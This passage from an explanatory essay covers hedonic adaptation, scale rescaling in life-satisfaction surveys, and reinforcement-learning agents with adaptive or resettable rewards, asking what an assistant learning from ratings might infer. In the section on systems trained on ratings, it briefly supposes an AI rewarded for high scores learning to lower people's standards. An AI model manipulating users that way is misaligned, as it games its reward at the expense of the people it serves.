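For the other events they examined, Clark and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis of complete adaptation. Marriage raised satisfaction most around the year of the wedding, and the boost then wore off. A new baby made mothers more satisfied for a short time, but when the child was two or three the effect was negative for both parents. Widowhood caused the sharpest initial drop, most of which had gone after two years. People who had divorced at least five years earlier were more satisfied than the comparison predicted.

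Yet *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, a 2007 review by Lucas, lists divorce and the death of a spouse alongside unemployment and disability as events with lasting effects. Lucas worked on both papers, and much of the evidence comes from the same German households, so the disagreement is very unlikely to be about the facts of people's lives.

Failing to reject complete adaptation doesn't establish it, especially for widowers. Clark and colleagues had only 123 of them, so a small permanent loss could easily have gone undetected.

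The choice of comparison matters more. A man's satisfaction might be 7.4 in the good years of his marriage, 6.6 in its last year and 7.1 five years after the divorce. He has then more than recovered compared with the last year, but is still 0.3 short of the good years. Real divorces in the German data look rather like this, with men at their lowest in the year before the divorce and women two years before it. Krämer's team analysed separation and divorce as different events and found a clear drop at the separation but no clear effect of the divorce itself, by which time the worst was often over.

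Widowhood has a milder version of the same problem, since women's satisfaction was already lower in the year before their husbands died, presumably because many of the husbands were ill. Doré and Bolger (2018), in *Population- and Individual-Level Changes in Life Satisfaction Surrounding Major Life Stressors*, found that satisfaction was reduced for years before divorce, bereavement and unemployment. Yearly interviews also make the timing imprecise. *Life Satisfaction Dynamics with Quarterly Life Event Data* (2011), which could place each event within a three-month period, concludes that people largely anticipate major events and adapt to them quickly.

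A person's own past may be the wrong baseline for measuring adaptation. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a study by Yap, Anusic and Lucas in which married people returned to their level of satisfaction before the wedding, which looks like complete adaptation. But similar people who stayed single became less satisfied over the same years, so marriage seems to have kept the couples above where they would otherwise have been. In a Swiss panel, too, the changes after marriage and disability were relatively long-lasting even after researchers allowed for the usual effects of age. An assistant that compares the woman's ratings only with her own from last year would miss a benefit like this.

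Finally, the people in these averages change over time. The curve for marriage describes only those who stay married, and widowed people leave the widowhood curve when they remarry. Clark and colleagues say they can only guess what happens to people who drop out of the panel. Recovery from widowhood will look better than it is if the loneliest people drop out, and worse if the most cheerful remarry.

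The evidence on divorce and widowhood still clearly shows a sharp early drop and a substantial recovery, but it does not establish that the recovery is complete.

### Money and housing

Lotteries are useful to researchers because chance picks the winners, so winners and losers should otherwise be alike. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini sent a survey to almost 5,000 Swedish lottery players, over a hundred times as many people as Brickman's team had in its groups of winners and controls. Stockholm University's *Does winning the lottery make you happier?* reports that winners were more satisfied with their lives many years later. They also tended to be happier, but that difference could have been due to chance.

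In a smaller German study, the benefit of a large lottery prize seemed to arrive late, whereas on the hedonic treadmill the pleasure should come first and then fade. According to the World Database of Happiness's *Study Oswald & Winkelmann (2008)*, it followed 198 winners and compared large prizes, worth about €31,500 on average, with small ones. After adjustments, satisfaction among winners of large prizes had changed by about 0.2 less than among winners of small ones in each of the first two years, and by 0.35 more in the third. With so few people this may be noise, but British winners of medium-sized prizes also seem to have gained nothing in the first year and to have had better mental health after two.

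People's standards clearly rise with their income from work. In 1971 the economist Bernard van Praag found that the more people had earned in the past, the more money they thought an income had to provide to be "good" or "sufficient". This "preference drift", which Clark and colleagues mention, is a rise in standards and not necessarily a loss of pleasure. Even if 60% of the benefit of a pay rise fades, the other 40% lasts as long as the job.

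Housing matters most for the woman in the flat, and the evidence on it is surprisingly good. *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* summarises a study in which Nakazato and Schimmack used the German panel to follow people from five years before a move to five years after it. People had been growing less satisfied with their old homes before they left, contrary to what a theory of adaptation predicts for a home that hasn't changed. The move made them more satisfied with their housing, and they stayed above their starting level. Their satisfaction with life as a whole hardly changed at any stage.

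An experiment with much poorer families had a similar result. Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga studied slum dwellers in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay who lived in shelters made of cardboard and tin. Some families, chosen at random, received prefabricated houses. Those families became much more satisfied with their housing and remained so. Their satisfaction with their quality of life also rose at first, but that gain disappeared within about 28 months.

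The chapter's explanation is that when people judge their lives as a whole, they think of their work, health and relationships, but not their home unless someone asks about it. That seems plausible, though it is hard to test, and it leaves open whether a sound roof makes ordinary days feel better. Whether ratings in general track feelings is a separate question. The woman may still like her flat a great deal even if her ratings of her days have dropped, and the assistant could find out by asking her about the flat.

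### Disability, and the difference between satisfaction and mood

Lucas also studied disability, using the German panel and a British one. Life satisfaction fell by a moderate to large amount when people became disabled and showed little recovery. *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* makes the fair objection that many of these people were old, and that their disability may have been one stage in a decline that ended in death. Their satisfaction may have stayed low because their condition was getting worse, rather than because they failed to adapt to a stable one. The findings may therefore not apply to a thirty-year-old who loses a leg.

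The chapter also describes a 2014 study by Bogart, which found that people born with impaired mobility were more satisfied with their lives than people who acquired it later. How long people had been disabled mattered less than whether they had been disabled from birth. People who had acquired a disability decades earlier were still less satisfied, so time alone doesn't seem to close the gap. The chapter suggests that people disabled from birth form their idea of a good life with the disability already part of it, while others have to revise an idea they formed before they were disabled. This gives some support to Barnes's trust in what disabled people say, since a woman born blind may have had no loss to explain away.

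These discouraging findings seem at odds with those for the dialysis patients, whose moods over a week were close to those of healthy people. The studies differed in what they measured as well as in the conditions they covered. People in Lucas's panels judged their whole lives, whereas the dialysis patients used palmtops to record how they felt at that moment. Luhmann and Intelisano note that the two measures can change at different rates after an event, and that they move in opposite directions after the birth of a child.

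*Job displacement and subjective well-being* used American data and found a gap between how men rated their lives after losing a job and how they felt during the day. Men who had lost a job one to two years earlier placed their lives about half a step lower on a ladder running from the worst possible life to the best. Their daily feelings were not clearly worse, and they may even have been slightly less stressed. Women did report more pain, sadness and stress in the first two years, but these differences then shrank.

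Mood can also recover very fast. In *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*, Greyling and Rossouw (2024) scored the emotional tone of tweets from ten countries around the first Covid lockdowns and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. The tone worsened both times and returned to its earlier level within two to three weeks. Tweets are a crude measure of mood, since people may have started tweeting about other topics without feeling any better. Still, the result is consistent with mood recovering in weeks while satisfaction takes years or doesn't recover.

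A value learner based on a man's daily mood may therefore infer that he has adapted to losing his job, while one based on what he says about his life may infer that he hasn't. Both could be accurate. In the model, *p* depends on the measure as well as the event.

### Where adaptation is weak

These figures are averages, and people vary widely around them. Personality is little help in predicting who will adapt. According to the UK Data Service, the British work on marriage, childbirth, widowhood and unemployment found that personality traits made no consistent difference to how people reacted. The woman's own earlier moves are a better guide, if her assistant has records of them.

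The averages are still a reasonable place to start when it doesn't. Based on them, someone considering a nicer flat will go on liking it as a flat, but it probably won't change how she feels about her life. It is up to her to decide whether that is worth the rent.

The three views largely agree about how to help a man who has been out of work for three years. His dissatisfaction hasn't faded, so there is hardly any adaptation to treat as a preference or a defect, and he would very likely tell an assistant that he wants a job. The assistant would help him more by working on his applications than by teaching him to appreciate his free mornings. He might come to enjoy the mornings more, but three years have not made him content with unemployment, and finding work usually restores most of the satisfaction people lost.

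## Whether feelings adapt or only the answers people give

Suppose the woman rated her life 7 out of 10 in the dark flat, and rates it 7 again a year after moving to the light one. Perhaps she felt better for a while after the move and then went back to feeling as she had before, which is hedonic adaptation. Or perhaps she has felt better ever since, but rates her life more strictly now that she knows what a good home is like, which is rescaling.

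| | How she feels, on her original scale | What her 0 to 10 covers, on her original scale | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 7 | 0 to 10 | 7 |
| A year later, if her feelings adapted | 7 | 0 to 10 | 7 |
| A year later, if she rescaled | 9 | 2 to 12 | 7 |

If she rescaled, nobody needs to decide whether her fading delight was a preference or a defect, because it didn't fade.

### The Easterlin paradox

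Economists' debate over whether feelings adapt, or only the answers people give, has mostly been about whole countries. In 1974 Richard Easterlin observed that richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time, yet a country's average happiness hardly changes as it grows richer over the decades. He explained this pattern, known as the Easterlin paradox, by a hedonic treadmill in which people's aspirations rise with their incomes, so they feel no better.

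Some economists doubt that there is a paradox to explain. According to *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019), Stevenson and Wolfers found in 2008 that well-being rose with national income in every country they considered except the United States. Brookings' *The paradox of unhappy growth* (2026) describes decades of declining well-being in the United States despite strong growth, so the exception has lasted.

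A similar puzzle arose among winners of a lottery for the right to migrate to New Zealand. Their real incomes rose substantially and they rated their new lives above their old ones, but their well-being scores were no higher than the losers'. The researchers attributed this to rescaling. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, reply that the hedonic treadmill would explain it equally well.

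Prati and Senik write the two explanations as equations. In the letters used for the flat, where *v* is her circumstances and *b* her baseline, they are:

treadmill: rating = *f*(*h*(*v*, *b*))

rescaling: rating = *f*(*h*(*v*), *b*)

Here *f* is the reporting function, which turns a feeling into a number. In the treadmill equation, the baseline affects the feeling *h*, so her utility function changes over time. In the rescaling equation, her feeling depends only on her circumstances and the baseline affects only the number she picks, so her reporting function changes over time. A higher baseline lowers the rating in both equations, so a series of ratings can't show which one is right.

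The scale can change by shifting or by stretching:

rating = (*h* − *k*) / *d*

The shift *k* is how far the worst imaginable life has risen, and the stretch *d* is how much the gap between the worst and best lives has widened. Someone who feels 8 will report 6 if the scale shifts up by 2, and about 7.3 if it stretches by 10%.

### Correcting the scale with memories

Prati and Senik try to work out from people's memories how they felt in the past. A man asked how satisfied he is today and how satisfied he was five years ago presumably uses his current scale for both answers. If he also rated his satisfaction five years ago, any difference between that rating and the one he now gives for the same time could come from a change in his scale.

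Prati and Senik's American data begin in 1959, when people rated their lives on a ladder running from the worst possible life to the best. The average was 6.58. In 1964 a new sample rated their current lives at 6.81 on average and their lives five years earlier at 5.92. Some of the gap between 6.58 and 5.92 is due to memory, and correcting for that adds 0.12, which raises the remembered figure to 6.04. If the scale only shifted, it rose by 6.58 − 6.04, or 0.54, and adding this to the 1964 average puts Americans at 7.35 on the 1959 ladder. If the scale only stretched, each step was worth 6.58 / 6.04, or 1.09 old steps, and multiplying the 1964 average by this puts them at about 7.4. They group the surveys into five-year periods and repeat the calculation through 2008.

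Prati and Senik got the 0.12 by interviewing 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart. On average, people remembered their earlier rating as 0.12 lower than it had been. Prati and Senik assume that few people change their scale in two weeks, and that the average error is the same after five years. To check the second assumption, they asked 557 people in Britain which income bracket they had been in one year and two years earlier. The average error was about the same for both.

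Between 1959 and 2008, American income per head almost tripled. Reported satisfaction rose by 0.7 points, but the rises coincided with changes in the surveys used, and no single source showed a clear trend. After correction for changes in how people use the scale, satisfaction roughly doubled if the scale only shifted. If it only stretched, satisfaction reached 17.2 on the 1959 ladder, about two and a half times its starting level.

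### Pandemic, war and parenthood

The correction can also lower estimated satisfaction. In France, 2020 looked like one of the happiest years on record, despite the lockdowns. But people's answers that year about the year before implied that the scale had shrunk by 3% or shifted down by 0.23 points, and the corrected series fell. Germans also reported higher satisfaction in 2020 than in earlier years, but in 2022 they remembered 2020 as clearly worse.

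Ukrainians reported the same average satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, before the full-scale invasion. After correcting for changes in how people used the scale, satisfaction fell by about two steps. If the scale only shifted, the best life Ukrainians could imagine in 2023 would have been an 8 on their 2018 scale. But the two surveys interviewed different people, and millions of Ukrainians had left the country by 2023, so some of the difference could come from a change in who answered.

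Another old puzzle is that people keep having children although their reported satisfaction tends to fall. In German interviews from the 1980s, a birth lowered reported satisfaction by 0.15 points. With the correction, it raised satisfaction by 0.20 if the scale stretched, and by a statistically negligible 0.05 if it shifted. The corrected effect was also positive in a British sample, but that sample had only 28 births. Prati and Senik report that the effect shrinks, and may turn negative, if they assume a larger memory error.

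The German results for bereavement are a reason to be wary of the stretching version. Losing a spouse lowered reported satisfaction by 0.60 points and shift-corrected satisfaction by 0.80, but stretch-corrected satisfaction by only 0.04. It is hard to believe that widowhood makes almost no difference to how people feel in the first year. There were only 70 bereavements, so the figure may be mostly noise.

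Prati and Senik's main argument for the corrected measure is that it fits people's lives more closely. In the German data, events such as marriage and job loss explained 1.1% of the variation in changes in reported satisfaction, compared with 1.5% after the stretch correction and 2.2% after the shift correction. In Britain, the share rose from 2.8% to 10% or more. The corrected measure also predicted marriages and births in the following year better than reported satisfaction did.

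But the method would probably give a better fit even if nobody rescaled. In the shift version, the corrected change for one person is today's rating minus the remembered one, less the constant for memory. Both ratings come from the same interview, so a bad mood on the day of last year's interview no longer affects the result. Someone who got married since last year's interview may also assume they were less happy before.

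There is some direct evidence that people notice their standards changing. Of 1,627 Americans, 42% said their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years earlier, and 20% said it was lower. About 30% saw no change at either end of the scale.

### Whether people remember feelings or work them out

People remember the past as worse than they rated it at the time. Easterlin thought this was because they recall their old circumstances rather than how they felt, then use today's standards to judge how satisfied they must have been. Anyone who believes that life has improved will therefore "remember" having been less happy.

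In the model of the flat, this would make the correction entirely wrong. Before the move, her circumstances and baseline are both 0, so she feels 0. Long after it, both are 4, so she feels 0 again. When asked how she felt in the old flat, she pictures the dark room, compares it with her current baseline of 4, and answers −4. The correction then counts the improvement of 4 in her circumstances as a gain in felt happiness, although she feels the same as she did before the move.

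On Easterlin's account, the corrected series measures *v* instead of *h*. That would explain why the American series rises with income and the Ukrainian one falls with the war, even if no rescaling occurred. The close match with national income is therefore weak evidence for rescaling, since both sides should expect it.

The two-week calibration can't rule this out, because circumstances hardly change in two weeks. The income test suggests that people remember a figure on a payslip reasonably well, but it covers only one and two years, while the American series depends on people remembering how satisfied they were five years earlier. Small errors also add up over the nine links in that series. Prati and Senik find that satisfaction still rises with a memory error of 0.6, five times their estimate. In the shift version, however, an error of that size would cut the rise from about 6 points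 to under 2, and an error of about 0.8 would erase it.

Prati and Senik accept that rescaling and the treadmill predict the same data, and they don't try to measure how much each contributes. The raw ratings give the right history only if nobody rescales, and the corrected series is right only if nobody adapts. Prati and Senik call both assumptions "implausibly extreme" and think American happiness probably rose but didn't double, which seems sensible but leaves a very wide range.

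### Measuring life events with a stretched scale

Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, tests for rescaling without relying on memory. If people's 0-to-10 scale now covers a wider range of feeling, losing a job should lower their ratings by fewer points than it used to, even if it hurts as much.

Harrison used about 650,000 observations from the German panel, covering 1991 to 2022, and tracked the short-run effects of five events: unemployment, separation, a partner's death, a new relationship and moving in together. To average them, he set each event's effect in the first five years to 1 and gave more weight to more precise estimates. By the end of the period, the average effect had fallen by about 35%.

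The results for individual events are less consistent. The effect of unemployment fell from roughly 0.6 points to 0.3, and the effect of moving in together also shrank clearly. There was weaker evidence that the effect of new relationships shrank. The effect of separation showed no clear change, and a partner's death seemed to hurt about 17% more than before. A stretched scale should shrink all five effects. Harrison answers that the data on deaths are too imprecise to count against a stretched scale, since they are compatible with anything from a 47% fall to a 72% rise.

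The events themselves may also have become less painful or less exciting. Krämer's suggestion that Germans now find new jobs more easily would explain the result for unemployment without rescaling. The average effect fell even after Harrison controlled for people's ages and for how common unemployment or single life was in their region. He can't rule out other causes, such as wider access to counselling, but he thinks rescaling is more plausible because such explanations seem ad hoc, are hard to test and probably wouldn't have occurred to anyone beforehand. Still, the effects of unemployment and of moving in together might well have changed for separate reasons.

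Another of his results fits poorly with the usual account of rescaling, in which people rate more strictly because rising incomes have raised their standards. If that were so, controlling for income should remove much of the fall. It didn't, and neither did controlling for the incomes of comparable people. Harrison concludes that if the scale is stretching, something other than rising material aspirations may be responsible, such as comparisons on social media.

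If the whole 35% fall is due to stretching, a German average of 7.4 in recent years equals about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s. This assumes that the bottom of the scale stayed still, which the test can't check, because shifting the whole scale doesn't change the differences between answers. If the bottom had dropped by about 4 points, average happiness would still be 7. Research on patients' quality of life has found shifts rather than stretches, so Harrison's test may miss the kind of rescaling most relevant to people after an illness or injury. Harrison and Prati have since proposed another correction, which accounts for the volatility of happiness (Wellbeing Research Centre, *A changing wellbeing scale?*, 2026).

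Both corrections treat the steps on the scale as equal in size. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) supports this with experiments in which people used scales only mildly unevenly. But *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) used long interviews to examine how people choose their answers, and found reasons to doubt that a rating means the same thing at different times.

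### What unhappy people do next

People's later actions offer a check on their ratings that depends on neither memory nor the size of life events. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 observations from three countries over four decades. They studied what INET Oxford's *Feelings ratings are highly predictive of future behaviour* calls "get-me-out-of-here" actions: moving home, changing partner, leaving a job and going to hospital. The lower people's ratings were, the more likely they were to take such an action later, and the relationship was nearly linear. Ratings generally predicted these actions better than a combined set of social and economic facts did, so people's answers aren't arbitrary, however they use the scale.

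One test for rescaling is whether the same rating still leads to the same action. Suppose that 20% of workers who feel 4 about their jobs leave within a year, and 10% of those who feel 6 do. If the scale shifts up by 2, workers who now report a 4 feel 6, so only 10% of them should leave. If their feelings have adapted and the scale hasn't moved, workers who report a 4 still feel 4, so 20% should leave.

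In practice the test is hard to interpret. Leaving a job or a marriage may have become easier, which would push the figure back towards 20% even if the scale had shifted. A stretched scale can also make the link between ratings and actions steeper or flatter, depending on how the chance of leaving varies with the feeling. And people's standards, rather than their feelings, may affect both how they rate their lives and whether they leave. The woman could enjoy her flat as much as ever, give it a 5 because she has seen better ones, and move out as readily as someone who was miserable there.

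### What this means for a system trained on ratings

An assistant that learns only from the woman's ratings of her flat might see them fall from 8 to 6, infer that she has lost some of her delight, and show her photographs of the dark flat to bring it back. If her ratings then recovered, the assistant would conclude that the photographs had worked. But her delight may never have faded. She may only have started rating more strictly, and the photographs may have made her more lenient again.

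A system rewarded for high ratings could learn to lower people's idea of the best possible life. That is probably easier than improving the lives they have, and the ratings may not distinguish between the two.

The opposite mistake is more worrying. A system that learned from French ratings in 2020 could infer that lockdown did people no harm, and one trained on Ukrainian ratings could infer the same about the war. If a man loses his friends and lowers his standard for a good life to match, he may go on reporting a 7 while he feels worse every month, and his assistant would detect no problem.

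Rescaling also affects how much weight to give the evidence on life events. If people's standards shift with their circumstances, their ratings will drift back towards the old level whether or not their feelings do. Apparent recoveries, such as those after widowhood, may therefore partly reflect changed standards. A lasting drop in ratings, such as many men report during long unemployment, is harder to explain away, because lower standards would have hidden some of the loss.

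An assistant could ask people directly how their feelings have changed. Kaiser and Prati (2025), in *Why you should measure subjective changes*, found that answers to such questions follow life events more closely than differences between separate ratings do, and depend less on the mood of the day. Asking "Do you enjoy the flat more or less than when you moved in?" is better than asking for another score. The answer still relies on memory, so Easterlin's objection also applies to it.

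The assistant could also ask her each year to rate the same written description of an imaginary tenant's flat. If her score for the description falls, she has probably become stricter. Researchers call such descriptions vignettes, and Harrison reports that studies using them typically find modest rescaling. But people may read the same description differently as their own lives change, and she might assume that the imaginary tenant has got used to the place as she has.

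Her moods from moment to moment may also help show whether her feelings have changed or only her answers. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger argued that rescaling should affect judgements of life as a whole but not momentary feelings. They found that circumstances had similar effects on both, and took this as evidence that people don't rescale much. A mood scale can presumably drift as well, but she has less reason to think about the best life she could have when she is asked "How do you feel right now?" If she is as cheerful on the balcony as she was in the first month and only her score for the flat has dropped, her standards have probably risen, and the assistant has no lost enjoyment to restore.

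## What adaptation does for a learning agent and what removing it would cost

If the woman's delight in her flat really has faded, an assistant that could restore it should first find out what the fading does for her. A common suggestion is that discontent keeps people looking for something better. Researchers can test part of this in simulation by building one agent that gets used to things and another that doesn't, then comparing what each achieves.

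### One reward for the designer, another for the agent

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, put reinforcement learning agents in small grid worlds with food on one square. The designer wants an agent to spend as many steps as possible on the food, so the objective reward is 1 for each step there and 0 almost everywhere else. But the agent doesn't have to learn from that number. The designer can give it a different, subjective reward, and will choose whichever one leads it to collect the most objective reward over its life. Dubey and colleagues considered subjective rewards of this form:

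*f* = *w*₁*r* + *w*₂(*r* − *Q*) + *w*₃(*r* − ρ)

Here *f* is the subjective reward for a step and *r* is the objective reward. *Q* is the agent's current estimate of the value of the action it just took, including later rewards. ρ is the aspiration level, which the designer sets. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much *f* depends on the objective reward itself, on that reward compared with the agent's expectation, and on that reward compared with the aspiration level.

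The expectation term, *r* − *Q*, most resembles hedonic adaptation. *Q* rises as the agent learns to expect food on a good square, much as the baseline *b* rises in the model of the flat, so the same food brings a smaller *f*. The comparison term, *r* − ρ, makes the agent hard to please, but it doesn't adapt, because in most of the simulations ρ is fixed however well the agent does.

After each step, the agent moves *Q* part of the way towards the sum of *f* and 99% of the value of the best next action. It usually takes the action with the highest *Q*, but occasionally takes a random one.

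For example, in a corridor of four squares, the agent starts on square 1, the food is on square 4, and every *Q* starts at 0. An agent that learns only from *r* gets no reward on squares 1 and 2, so it has no reason to prefer moving forward to moving back, and it wanders until it happens to reach the food. An agent with only the expectation term also wanders, because it expects no reward and gets none, so it has no disappointment to learn from.

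An agent with only the comparison term and an aspiration of 0.95 gets 0 − 0.95 on square 1, so the value of that square turns negative. Square 2 now looks better because the agent hasn't visited it and its value is still 0. The same happens on squares 2 and 3. On square 4 the agent gets 1 − 0.95, or 0.05, which is just enough to make it stay.

### Which term does the work

Dubey and colleagues then moved to larger grids with walls and hazards, and searched for the best settings for each kind of agent. These are the average objective rewards over 100 layouts:

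| World | Plain reward | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, food stays put | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small grid, agent sent elsewhere after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Small grid, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid, agent sent elsewhere after each meal | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

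Comparison accounts for most of the benefit in every environment. In the two small grids where the food stays put, expectation adds almost nothing, and an agent that combined it with the plain reward scored 1,322, the same as the plain agent. The results in these grids therefore support the claim that high standards help an agent learn, but not that getting used to things does.

When the food moves, expectation starts to matter, because the agent has to give up on a square that used to be good. Suppose that in the corridor each agent has been sitting on the food long enough for its *Q* to settle, and then the food disappears. With the relevant weights at 1 and *Q* moving a tenth of the way each step, the learning rule gives:

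| Agent | Settled value of the food square | *f* just after the food goes | Steps until the square looks no better than an untried move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 100 | 0 | Never (still worth 95 after 52 steps) |
| Expectation only | 0.99 | −0.99 | Never, though 90% of the value goes in 22 steps |
| Comparison only | 5 | −0.95 | 52 |
| Expectation and comparison | 1.04 | −1.99 | 7 |

The plain agent values its square so highly that finding no food there barely affects it. An agent that has adapted to the food never valued the square as highly, so it reacts strongly when the food is missing. This is the best evidence in the simulations that adaptation is useful, although adding it to comparison brought only a modest further gain of about 7% in the full grid.

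The cost of removing adaptation may be even smaller. In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) ran agents of the same kinds in similar grids, with 300 layouts. When the food moved, the plain agent scored 1,587, the expectation agent 2,371 and the comparison agent 4,171. An agent with both expectation and comparison scored 4,194, only 23 more than the agent with comparison alone.

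They also tried a signal loosely modelled on chronic pain, which subtracted a nearly constant amount from the agent's reward. It raised the plain agent's score from 1,587 to 4,143, about as much as a well-chosen aspiration did, which suggests that an agent can do well without its pleasures fading. The "well-being" of these agents was negative throughout their lives, except when reaching the food brought it up to zero.

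### When discontent does harm

An aspiration can be too high or too low. Dubey and colleagues point out that an agent with an aspiration of −0.1 gets 0.1 for standing on an empty square, so it has little reason to search and will probably never find the food. If the aspiration is far too high, every square scores very badly, and the agent has little to guide it.

In the large grid, even the best fixed aspiration did some damage. The agent went back to a starting area after each meal, and every visit made the squares there look worse. Eventually it began to avoid the food so as not to be sent back. One agent standing next to the food had learned a three-step route to it.

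The expectation term fixed this because once the agent expects a starting square to be bad, getting 0 there is better than expected, so the square's value stops falling. The agent benefited from adapting to something bad. An assistant that removed all adaptation would remove this benefit, but one that slowed only adaptation to gains would preserve it.

Aspirations that change over a lifetime can do better than fixed ones. In the large grid, lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through helped. In a different test, agents chose repeatedly among ten options whose average payoffs drifted constantly. The best policy raised the aspiration at every step and earned 34,609 points, compared with 32,220 for the plain agent and 30,880 for one with a fixed aspiration. The successful agent's subjective reward kept falling as its earnings grew, which is about as close as these simulations come to the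 hedonic treadmill. But when the ten options were nearly equal, comparison made the agents dissatisfied without bringing extra reward. Someone choosing among almost identical flats could be in the same position.

### Why a limited signal has to move

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, the economists Rayo and Becker (2007) give a reason for adaptation that doesn't involve exploration. They treat happiness as a flawed instrument for ranking options. They assume that it has upper and lower limits, and that a person can't tell two feelings apart if the difference is too small.

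Suppose the woman's feelings run from 0 to 10 and she can't detect a difference of less than 0.5. If that scale covers every home from a tent to a palace, rated from 0 to 100, two flats must differ by 5 points before she feels any difference. If it covers only homes rated from 45 to 55, she can feel a difference of half a point. Once she moves to a flat rated 60, though, it and similar flats all feel like a 10, and she can't rank them until the scale shifts to cover 55 to 65. That shift lowers her feeling about her own flat from a 10 to a 5.

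Rayo and Becker compare this to a pupil that widens in the dark, or a computer's floating decimal point. Neuroscientists call the general idea efficient coding: a signal with a limited range should spend it on the differences that are likely to come up. Both flaws are necessary to the argument. If happiness had no limits, feelings could be so steep that any difference registered, and if people could detect the tiniest difference, a fixed scale would do. (Gregory's argument also begins with a ceiling on happiness, but it concerns what feelings are fitting, and this one concerns what they can detect.)

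In this model, the best reference point is a forecast of what a person can achieve, given everything known so far. If good luck tends to last, last year's result is the best forecast, so she is happy only when she beats it. Her peers' success also enters the forecast when they share her luck. Her average happiness is then the same every year, however much she has achieved.

Decent evidence suggests that momentary happiness depends on expectations. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) had 26 people choose between safe sums and gambles 150 times, and asked them every few rounds how happy they were. On average, people turned £20 into £28.51, yet their happiness was 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could be chance. Their answers could be predicted from a running total of recent safe winnings,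 the expected values of the gambles they chose, and how far the results beat expectation. This last factor had more weight than the expected values.

Each event's influence shrank to 61% of its previous strength with every round, so a pound won five rounds earlier had 8% of the effect of a pound won just now. The same equation fitted 18,420 people who played on their phones. Rutledge and colleagues conclude that happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected, and they mention that their account would predict the treadmill if expectations kept updating. But they studied small prizes over a few minutes, and a home is much larger and lasts much longer. Their result is also slightly awkward for the exploration argument, because the surprise they found in people resembles the expectation term, the term that helped the agents least in unchanging worlds.

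Samuel Gershman's *Subjective functions* proposes using that term to choose the agent's goals. The agent pursues goals that it expects to surprise it pleasantly. The expected surprise is *V* − *V̂*, where *V* is the reward a goal would actually bring and *V̂* is the agent's current estimate. An agent that simply maximised reward would reach the end of a maze and stay there, or repeat the same route forever. Gershman's agent is no longer surprised by a goal it has mastered, so it moves on to something it can't yet do.

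Such an agent would also find it hard to fool itself, because if it rated everything highly, its expectations would rise to match and the surprise would vanish. Gershman allows for a mixture of surprise and plain value, equal to *V* minus a fraction of *V̂*. This has the same form as *v* − *pb*, the version of the flat example in which only a share *p* of the effect fades. A creature that adapts partially can therefore seek new things without becoming indifferent to the good ones it has. The proposal is still theoretical, and Gershman says it isn't yet a practical algorithm.

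### Hunger, and a button that ends it

Other models treat pleasure like the control of body temperature or blood sugar. The body has a target, deviation from it creates a drive, and reward is the reduction in that drive. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews this work and notes that for such an agent, maximising reward is the same as staying close to the target. These models also explain why food tastes better to hungry people. If the drive is the square of the need, a meal that lowers the need from 0.8 to 0.5 gives a reward of 0.39, while one that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2 gives 0.21.

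The essay *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* treats the hedonic treadmill as a loop of this kind. It argues that such loops stop animals from pursuing any one thing without limit and are among the main ways the brain keeps itself from wireheading, "with surprising but partial success". This explains satiation well, but it fits the example of the flat less well, because there the woman's target has moved.

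Still, these models allow a direct test of what happens when an agent can switch off its own dissatisfaction. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each agent had needs that built up over time, and it earned reward for relieving them by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Some agents could also reset all their needs to zero without penalty. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in 2 with it.

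The agents failed even though reaching the goal would have earned them more. Relieving needs could never earn more than 0.75 in total, while pressing the button once or twice and then reaching the goal would have earned at least 1.46. The agents instead kept their needs very low and acted almost at random. In one setting, 20 of 20 runs succeeded with the needs and no button, 11 of 20 with no needs, and 1 of 20 with the needs and the button. A penalty of 0.1 per press brought success back to 20 of 20 runs.

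Metoyer found that most of the agents had never learned the task, rather than learning it and then losing interest. A free source of contentment may therefore be more dangerous to someone who is still learning how to live than to an adult who already has a job and friends, so this result may be a weaker warning against giving the woman a pill for her discontent than it sounds. The agents also learned no faster when their needs refilled than when each need gave a reward only once, and a simple bonus for novelty was better for exploring.

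### Useful to whom

None of this yet shows that anyone should keep adaptation. In the simulations, the designer chooses the subjective reward without regard for the agent's happiness. Dubey and colleagues found that the highest-scoring agents tended to be moderately unhappy, but this didn't count against the design. For humans, the "designer" is evolution, which favours whatever leaves more descendants, and the woman may not want any.

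Rayo and Becker show how far the two interests can diverge. In one version of their model, a person who understood her own habits might do badly on purpose this year so that next year would feel better. Perhaps people don't do this because they are unaware of how they will adapt. The woman's mistaken forecast about the flat similarly leads her to the plan with the better circumstances. If evolution selected for good circumstances, an assistant that corrected her forecast would work against that.

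But the woman also wants good circumstances, at least to some extent. The food in the grid could stand for a better job or a home nearer her father. If *v* is what matters to her, the fading of her delight may help by getting her to look for the next improvement, though it seemed simply a fault when the only plans were to move or to improve the old place bit by bit. An assistant that kept her delighted could leave her with a higher *h* but, some years later, a lower *v* than she would otherwise have had.

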